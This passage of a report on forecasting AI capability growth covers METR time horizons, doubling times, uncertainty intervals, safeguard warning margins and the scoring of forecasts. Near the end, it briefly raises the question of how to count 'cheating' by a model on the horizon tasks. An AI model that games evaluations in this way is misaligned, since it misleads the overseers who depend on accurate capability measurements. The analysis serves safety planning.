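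That claim can be true while the 50% horizon grows quickly. Suppose we fit METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, using the geometric mean of each band's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length. In March the steepness is 1.0 and the 50% horizon is 51 minutes. By October the steepness has fallen to 0.66 and the 50% horizon has risen to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, which would be a doubling time of about a year and a half.

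This calculation is crude because it fits two constants to two points and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than either band. But it shows how the same results can support both sides. Agents got much better at long tasks that they usually fail, but became hardly more reliable on short ones. Comments under *METR Time Horizons* describe a similar split in METR's data in early 2026, when the 80% trend seemed to have returned to its earlier slope while the 50% trend had not. A forecaster should run every check for acceleration at the success rate the forecast is about.

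OpenAI's figures for March and October give the average speed of change over those seven months, but two dates can't show whether that speed changed. The selection problem also remains, since researchers may have given the agents harder tasks over time.

A project with a fixed goal avoids that problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, although METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

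Such small gains make it unlikely that agents working alone drive the acceleration at Anthropic. This is consistent with METR's account, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

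### Telling a one-off step from a lasting change

A breakpoint shows that growth became faster, and the forecaster still has to decide whether it will stay faster. In the invented series, the horizon after month 60 could take either course:

| | Month 60 | Month 72 | Month 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time never changed from 7 months | 6.3 hours | 21 hours | 68 hours |
| Doubling time returns to 7 months after month 60 | 15.5 hours | 51 hours | 166 hours |
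| Doubling time stays at 4 months | 15.5 hours | 124 hours | 990 hours |

Even a temporary speed-up permanently brings later dates forward. A year of faster growth leaves the horizon 2.4 times as long as it would otherwise have been, so every later threshold arrives nine months sooner. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same calculation for the real trend. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and growth then returned to its former pace, they would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress.

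Horizon measurements alone are slow to show which scenario is occurring. Six months after month 60, the two faster scenarios differ by a factor of only 1.6, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 4.3. After a year they differ by a factor of 2.4, and even then we would need measurements of several models to tell them apart with confidence.

Looking at the causes may give an answer sooner. If reinforcement learning was responsible, growth should slow as its share of training compute becomes large, which *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027. In October 2026, METR found at Anthropic that AECI had kept rising at the faster rate, which is evidence against such a slowdown for that measure. Measuring progress on tasks that are hard to check would also help, since a speed-up caused only by automatic rewards should be much weaker on them.

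If AI-assisted research caused the acceleration, better models should speed up the research that produces the next ones, so the faster pace should last or increase until something else limits it. METR saw no evidence of a major limit in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible limits had changed several times during the study. A developer could test this explanation by giving some randomly chosen teams an older assistant for a few months and comparing how much they and the other teams improve the models. If the teams with the older assistant did nearly as well, the developer would need to look for the cause elsewhere, such as in its spending, staff or training methods.

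## Setting an interval that covers the real uncertainty

A forecaster who cannot tell whether a faster pace will last needs an interval wide enough to cover both possibilities. Most published intervals are narrower than that, because the usual methods account for only some of the ways a forecast can go wrong.

### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | What could turn out differently | Example |
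|---|---|---|
| Sampled questions | Another set of tasks would give another score | Often a factor of 2 either way in a METR horizon |
| Training seeds | The same recipe can produce a model with or without an ability | Runs at one scale can split into two groups |
| Fitted parameters | Slightly different scores give a different slope | METR's doubling time of 207 days has an interval of 166 to 240 |
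| Curve shape | Several formulas fit the past equally well | Central dates for a 125-year horizon differ by two and a half years |
| Change of regime | The process behind the trend changes | METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four |
| Quality of testing | Better tools or prompts raise the score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 62% in another |

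Converting these errors into months makes them easier to compare. With a doubling time of four months, a factor-of-2 error in the horizon moves every forecast date by four months. An error in the growth rate moves distant dates more than near ones. In an example from Kwa and colleagues that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, halving that horizon delays the arrival of a one-month horizon by about seven months, but doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. A forecast for next year therefore depends mostly on how accurately the current horizon is measured, while a forecast for the 2030s depends mostly on the growth rate and the shape of the curve.

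### How a bootstrap interval works

A bootstrap estimates how much a result, such as a model's score of 30% on a 200-question test, would vary if the test contained different questions.

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the model's score on the new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
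4. Sort the 10,000 scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining scores run from about 24% to 36%, which is the 95% interval.

This assumes the questions are unrelated. If they come in 20 families of ten, and a model that can solve one question in a family can solve them all, the test contains only 20 independent data points. The forecaster then has to draw whole families, and the interval widens to 10–50%.

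For this reason, METR's bootstrap draws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the logistic curve every time. Attempts at the same task need to be grouped just as related tasks do. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system tried the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard model would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore carry much less information than single attempts at eight tasks, and a bootstrap that drew only attempts would give far too narrow an interval.

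Even so, METR's intervals for recent models are wide and lopsided. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) explains that a model's horizon can be estimated precisely only from tasks it solves about half the time, and the suite has few tasks long enough for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, but those results barely help determine whether its horizon is 8 hours or 30. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) similarly criticizes the original suite for having just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during 2025.

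Adding more long tasks can narrow the interval. When METR (2026) roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### What the resampling leaves out

A bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from what was resampled. The interval for METR's doubling time, for example, shows how much the estimate would vary with different tasks if the growth rate stayed constant. It does not account for a change in that rate, and the doubling time since 2024 is well below the interval's lower end.

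*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) examines several sources of uncertainty that the intervals for single models omit. One is the choice of success curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%.

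The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is crude, and METR cannot rule out any correction between zero and 60% for frontier models.

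Both problems suggest that recent horizons are too high. Yet lowering the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes only 0.65 doublings, or less than three months of progress at the recent pace. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Leaving out the 34 public tasks, for example, cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

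Weak testing biases the result in the other direction, because better prompts and tools usually raise a model's score. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the agent software, or scaffold, for each of two models and used nearly the same scaffold for the others, so they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound. METR later tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on its tasks and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. This doesn't hold for every benchmark, since scores on SWE-bench Verified do differ between scaffolds. A forecaster who has tested a model in only one scaffold should extend the interval further towards early dates than towards late ones.

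### Four shapes that fit the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed METR's enlarged suite, with models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It used a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability distribution for each unknown constant, called the prior, and updates it with the data. If the statistical model and the prior are right, the resulting 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the quantity being estimated.

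Moss gave each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty that rises, on average, with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Ability could follow one of four shapes over time. A straight line makes the horizon grow exponentially, a quadratic makes it grow faster than exponentially, a power law allows either faster or slower growth, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

| Shape of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
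|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are means with 95% intervals. (Moss appears to use calendar months of about 730 hours. A 167-hour working month would arrive about nine months sooner on the linear shape.)

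All four shapes fit about equally well, with only small differences when Moss scored how well each one predicts a result left out of the fit. This is a weak test of forecasting because the fit still includes the same system's other results. The score mostly measures how well a shape fills gaps in past data.

The quadratic model's mean date for a 125-year horizon is 18 months before the start of the linear model's interval. Each interval is therefore an estimate of when the horizon will reach 125 years if that model's shape is correct. Moss warns that even these conditional intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

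Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the shapes would not fit the earlier years well. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their scores were still close. The older models add a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well, and Moss did not try a line with a breakpoint. The longer record may still narrow the choice, as Kwa expected, but this refit did not show that.

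#### A dispute about the 80% horizon

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can describe either a task of average difficulty for its length or a random task of that length. The second definition gives a much shorter horizon because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

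Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the second definition, since it fits its curve to every task at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. Moss later withdrew the claim that METR uses the first definition, though the two sides still disagreed about what METR's figure measures. With the linear shape, the choice of definition moves the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030, so a forecast of an 80% horizon should state which definition it uses.

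### The case for an S-curve

Every physical process that grows exponentially must slow down eventually, but it is hard to tell when. If the horizon follows a sigmoid, it is 10% below its initial exponential curve when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below when it reaches half. METR's error for a single model is often a factor of 2, so one measurement can hardly reveal the slowdown before the horizon is halfway to its ceiling.

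Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time-horizon series had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and estimated the inflection date as 6 June 2025.

The result Ge and colleagues report depends heavily on how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of 2 counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in minutes. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of 100 then adds about 11 to the total, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and over a few months almost any growth looks like a straight line. The sigmoid's mean squared error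 was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair because the two fits minimise different errors.

Their second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids, and the second term applies only to reasoning models. If each technology takes off as the previous one levels off, the product can look exponential for years. It flattens once the last technology has matured, unless somebody invents another. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026 the fitted curve is close to METR's exponential, so results from models released before then could not have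 been used to tell which forecast was better.

Ge and colleagues present all this as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue. They also acknowledge that they tested the fits only on the data used to make them.

#### Calling the bend too early

Later models count against the simple sigmoid, which has its inflection in June 2025. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, and the horizons on either side of that date were 110 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5. The ceiling must therefore have been roughly four hours, or about six on the enlarged suite, where GPT-5's horizon is 50% longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

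Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the paper as its leading example of the common mistake of predicting too soon that a trend will level off. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall, but it didn't. These cases show that people often make this mistake, but they were chosen because the forecasts failed. The essay's example of the airspeed record shows that growth can also stop for good.

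Where nobody understands the process, the essay proposes Lindy's law as a default, which is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One version gives the probability that a trend of age $a$ survives for another $s$ years:

$$P(\text{survives}) = \frac{a}{a + s}$$

The trend in AI is about seven years old, counting from 2019, so the chance that it changes within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

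The answer depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Epoch's index began rising faster in April 2024, and a trend that began then is only two and a half years old, so the same formula gives it a 44% chance of changing within two years. The law also doesn't predict whether growth will slow down or speed up. It is still useful because it keeps a forecaster from assigning zero probability to a change in trend.

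### The case for growth faster than exponential

Kwa and colleagues give the main argument for a curve that bends upwards. A system that could complete every task human experts can, of any length, at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if developers ever build such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Automated research could cause this, and Kwa and colleagues think AI will probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

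The AI Futures model, a forecast of when AI will automate coding and then AI research, allows for this kind of growth. Its parameter for the shape is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. A simplified version shows how much depends on it. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

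$$t_n = T\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes $T$ months and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only $T/(1-r)$ months. With $T$ at four months and $r$ at 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

| Time for each doubling relative to the last | 4 doublings | 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|
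| 0.90 | 14 months | 31 months |
| 0.95 | 15 months | 41 months |
| 1.00 | 16 months | 56 months |
| 1.05 | 17 months | 78 months |
| 1.10 | 19 months | 112 months |

Fourteen doublings would take a 15-hour horizon to about 120 working years. The five cases reach four doublings within five months of each other, a gap little larger than a factor-of-2 error in one horizon would cause, but their dates for fourteen doublings span almost seven years.

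The real model shows the same sensitivity. As Kwa points out in a post for METR, changing this one parameter can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on its value. Moss had the same problem with a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, because the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

The argument about infinite horizons is sound, and it justifies giving some probability to faster-than-exponential growth. But "at some point" could mean next year or several decades from now, so the curvature can't be derived from it. A forecaster who takes the curvature from a model like this one should publish the dates for several values of it.

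### Combining the shapes

When the data cannot choose between shapes, the forecaster can give each one a weight and add up the probabilities. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability under shape $i$ that the crossing happens by date $t$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then

$$F(t) = \sum_i w_i F_i(t)$$

Averaging the ends of the intervals is a tempting shortcut, and it is wrong. For Moss's linear and quadratic shapes it gives January 2030 to January 2033 for a 125-year horizon. Adding the probabilities with equal weights gives a 95% interval of September 2028 to August 2033, which is almost two years wider. (These calculations approximate each of Moss's distributions with a lognormal curve that starts in January 2026.)

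The weights matter most in the tails. In the next table, the S-curve never reaches 125 years.

| Weights: linear, quadratic, S-curve | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Below 0.1% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 7% | 51% | 83% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 3% | 25% | 53% |

The linear shape gives almost no chance of a crossing before 2029, so the probability of a crossing that early is proportional to the weight on the quadratic. If the S-curve's weight comes out of the linear share, it doesn't affect the early dates, but it greatly lowers the probability for 2032. With 10% of the weight on an S-curve that never crosses, an 80% interval starts in August 2029 and has no latest date.

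Small weights have a surprisingly large effect on forecasts of rare outcomes. With the linear shape alone, the chance of a crossing reaches 1% by April 2031. Giving the quadratic a 3% weight moves that date 20 months earlier, to August 2029.

The fits are nearly tied, so a forecaster has to base the weights on other evidence. The S-curve would deserve more weight if reinforcement learning was the main cause of the recent speed-up, and the upward-bending shapes would deserve more if AI-assisted research was. The forecaster can also check how often each shape would have predicted later results correctly, and should keep some weight for shapes that nobody has proposed. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the forecast only if the forecaster publishes the weights and the date for each shape.

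### From an interval to a warning margin

A developer that forecasts a dangerous capability needs to know when to start work on safeguards. The margin has to cover the time between tests as well as the time that the safeguards take to build. If a developer tests every $\Delta$ months, needs $L$ months to prepare, and expects the horizon to double every $T$ months, it should act when the horizon reaches

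$$H_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{H_{\text{threshold}}}{2^{(\Delta + L)/T}}$$

Suppose the developer has decided that a 40-hour horizon in a hazardous field requires new safeguards. It tests every three months and needs five months to prepare.

| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 2.1 months | 14 times | 2.9 hours |

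The last row uses the pace that METR's study of Anthropic implies. If the measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2, each of these values should be halved. The margin is calculated from the fast end of the doubling-time interval, because a margin calculated from the central estimate will be too short about half the time.

How far a developer should go toward the fast end of the range depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. If a warning comes too late, a model may be in use inside or outside the company before anyone has secured it, and the company may be unable to undo the harm. A warning that comes too early costs money, delays products, and can make people take the next warning less seriously, so a developer cannot just choose the earliest imaginable date.

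If every month of lateness costs $c_L$ and every month of earliness costs $c_E$, the expected cost is lowest when the safeguards are ready on the date by which the probability of a crossing is

$$F(t) = \frac{c_E}{c_E + c_L}$$

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, that probability is 10%. In the invented LabPlan forecast from the first section, the 10% date is 1 March 2027 and the median is 15 September 2027. If the safeguards take four months to build, the developer should start by 1 November 2026, whereas someone planning around the median would start in mid-May 2027. If being late is 99 times as bad, the right date is the one with a 1% chance of an earlier crossing, and the plan then depends on the small weights given to fast curves.

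#### Testing at steps of effective compute

Developers' early safety frameworks did not need to predict the date a capability would emerge. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every twofold increase.

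Under this rule, testing becomes more frequent when development speeds up. At the growth rates used earlier to convert compute into dates, with algorithms improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows 15- to 27-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes five to six months.

But equal steps in compute don't produce equal gains in ability. On the invented benchmark from the first section, going from 10²³ to 4×10²³ FLOP raises the score from 28% to 41%, and the next fourfold step raises it to 70%. A developer could pass one test comfortably and have a much more capable model by the next. Effective compute is also hard to calculate because the yearly gain from algorithms is uncertain.

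#### OpenAI's seven months

OpenAI's current framework has two levels for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes that treatment as a precaution. On 1 September, just under seven months after that launch, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

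If a developer had waited for High before starting on safeguards for Critical, and the safeguards took nine months to build, they would have been two months late. The models may also have gone from High to Critical in less than the seven months between the announcements, because the first label was a precaution and GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below the High threshold.

The more specific warning came much later. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Astra reaching Critical. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the level 25 days after the warning.

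## Scoring forecasts against later results

Once the results are known, anyone can check whether a forecast's central estimate was close and whether its interval was wide enough. This check means little if the forecaster can still change the forecast, the question or the scoring rule, so all three need to be set in advance.

### Fixing the forecast and the outcome

The forecaster publishes a dated copy of the forecast and does not change it. Any later revision is a separate forecast with its own score. A single paper can also contain two versions of a forecast. In the paper by Pimpale and colleagues, the abstract gives 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified at the beginning of 2026, but the list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. Whoever scores the paper should choose one pair before looking up the result.

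The outcome needs to be defined just as carefully, because published measurements can change. In March 2026, METR corrected its tracker, lowering recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available or had never been near the frontier. A forecast should therefore also say how it will be scored if nobody tests the relevant model on the version of the task suite it names.

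METR also asks readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. The tracker had no horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The longest horizon METR has reported by some date can therefore be shorter than the longest horizon of any public model, so a forecast should state which of the two it means. It should also state how to count cheating, because otherwise the same question could have several answers for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

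### Proper scoring rules and baselines

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. For a single event, the Brier score can be written as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference, it would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the forecaster would expect a better score from exaggerating.

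The logarithmic score, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but logarithmic scores of 2.3 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty.

Forecasts of a quantity often consist of a few percentiles. If $q$ is the forecast for percentile $\tau$ (written as a fraction) and $y$ is the outcome, the quantile score is

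$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For an 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast $q$, and 0.2 for each unit by which it falls short. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by setting $q$ to the value they think the outcome has a 20% chance of exceeding. For time horizons, the natural unit is a doubling.

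A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Two simple baselines are a forecast of no change and a continuation of the old trend. If $S$ is the forecast's penalty and $S_0$ the baseline's, then the forecast's skill is $1 - S/S_0$. A skill of zero means that the forecast scored no better than the baseline.

### Counting the independent tests

Twenty benchmark forecasts are not twenty tests if one advance moved all the scores. If the errors on $n$ benchmarks all have variance of the same size and an average correlation of $r$, their mean is as informative as that of

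$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\,r}$$

independent errors. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9.

Suppose 18 of the 20 forecasts were too low. If the errors were independent, a forecaster equally likely to miss in either direction would have at least 18 too low only 0.02% of the time, so this forecaster would clearly be biased. But with only two independent forecasts, both would be too low by luck a quarter of the time.

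Checking intervals also takes many tests. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, there is a 12% chance that their 80% intervals will contain six or fewer of ten outcomes.

Small probabilities are hard to check. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.01, and someone who said 1% will get 0.0001. Both scores are so close to the perfect score of 0 that we can learn little from them. Even if 10% is the right probability, we would need 29 independent questions of this kind for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event.

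### Backtests with a moving cut-off

Backtesting lets a forecaster run more tests without waiting years for results. The forecaster picks a past date, makes a forecast using only data from before it, and compares the forecast with what happened, then repeats the process with later dates. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting to all the groups before it.

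These forecasts are not fully independent because they share data and sometimes even a target. In their pass-rate study, Schaeffer and colleagues raised the compute limit for the fitted models step by step, but every fit predicted the same Pythia model. This is a good way to find out how close the fitted models must be to the target, but it counts as only one test of whether the method works on other models.

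A backtest also tests a method only against changes that have already happened. The invented horizon from the section on acceleration doubled every 7 months until month 48 and every 4 months afterwards. Twelve-month forecasts that extended the seven-month trend from months 24 and 36 would have been exactly right, so a backtest run in month 48 would have shown no error. A forecast made the same way from month 48 would have been too low by a factor of 2.4.

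#### How hindsight gets in

It is easy to keep later results out of a forecast, but information about them can enter in other ways. To guard against this, Pimpale and colleagues left out the benchmark they wanted to predict when they calculated general capability from benchmark scores, and used only the data available before each cut-off.

Elo ratings are harder to restrict to what was known at the cut-off, because today's rating for an old model reflects votes comparing it with models released years later. A backtest that uses today's ratings gives the forecaster information from after the cut-off. Benchmark scores can cause a similar problem when researchers test an old model long after its release, because a forecaster at the time would not have had those scores.

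The choice of models can also leak later information into a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues left out some heavily overtrained checkpoints that another group had identified as abnormal. This makes sense for studying the law, but a forecaster working before that discovery would have kept them in. Choosing benchmarks because their scores later rose also leaks information, and most tests of hinted forecasts have this weakness.

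Finally, a forecaster can overfit by trying many methods. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods, whose typical errors for the best models ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 points. Because these errors are noisy, the method with the lowest error will probably have a higher one on new data. The forecaster can get a fair estimate by choosing a method on the earlier cut-offs and testing it only once on the last. Registering a prediction before the result exists, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, avoids most of these problems.

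### What forecasters expected in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted what the best scores would be at the end of June 2022 on benchmarks including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
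|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |

The outcome on MATH was far outside the range that the forecasters had considered likely. It came from Minerva, a model that Google published in the last days of June. The previous published best was about 7%, so if Google had waited another week, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high. When a single release can change the outcome this much, a forecaster should give values for several dates.

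The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked for forecasts further ahead. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results AI achieved.

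| Result by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad, the logarithmic scores are 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, did worse. But all four rows of the table depend heavily on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

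The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts. Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, so its forecasts can't be fully scored for years. In 2026, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress, which suggests that the earlier error persists.

### SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts in February 2025. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, then used the Elo rating to predict its benchmark score. By January 2026, the best published result on SWE-bench Verified was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark's maintainers measured about 74% for the same model with a minimal scaffold.

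| | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 33% | 62% |
| Forecast | 54% | 87% |
| Outcome | About 74% | About 81% |
| Error | 20 points too low | 6 points too high |
| Error of a no-change forecast | 41 points too low | 19 points too low |

Both forecasts clearly beat a forecast of no change, with a skill of about 0.5 for the simple scaffold and 0.7 for the best ones. The comparison for the simple scaffold is rough because the forecast assumed runs would stop after 50 messages, and the maintainers' scaffold allows longer runs. This difference may explain part of the 20-point gap. The extra reasoning that newer models do while answering, which the method left out, probably explains another part.

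The overestimate for the best scaffolds was well within the uncertainty Pimpale and colleagues had stated. Their 95% interval for the date of a 90% score extended to September 2027.

A month after the forecast date, findings from OpenAI made the outcome harder to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a model that solved problems properly could score at most about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. The true limit is probably higher, because a test that rejects some correct solutions may accept others. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

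Neither finding changes how the forecast should be scored, since it was about the score on SWE-bench Verified as it stood. But both affect what we can infer from that score about programming ability. Pimpale and colleagues' curve has a ceiling of 100%, so a model at 81% might have been closer to solving every fair problem than the curve implies.

### Scoring Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra's forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 is a good worked example because she gave a 20th percentile (15 hours), a median (24 hours) and an 80th percentile (40 hours).

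The forecast runs until 31 December 2026, so it has no final score yet, but its score for each possible outcome is easy to calculate. Each score in the table below is the sum of the three quantile scores, in doublings, and lower is better. The baselines have medians of 5 hours (no change), 18 hours (the old seven-month trend) and 48 hours (the four-month trend). Each has the same relative spread as Cotra's forecast, so only the medians differ.

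| Forecast median | Outcome 16 hours | Outcome 24 hours | Outcome 48 hours | Outcome 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 5 hours | 2.06 | 2.94 | 4.44 | 6.03 |
| Seven-month trend, 18 hours | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.67 | 3.26 |
| Cotra, 24 hours | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 2.63 |
| Four-month trend, 48 hours | 1.98 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 1.13 |

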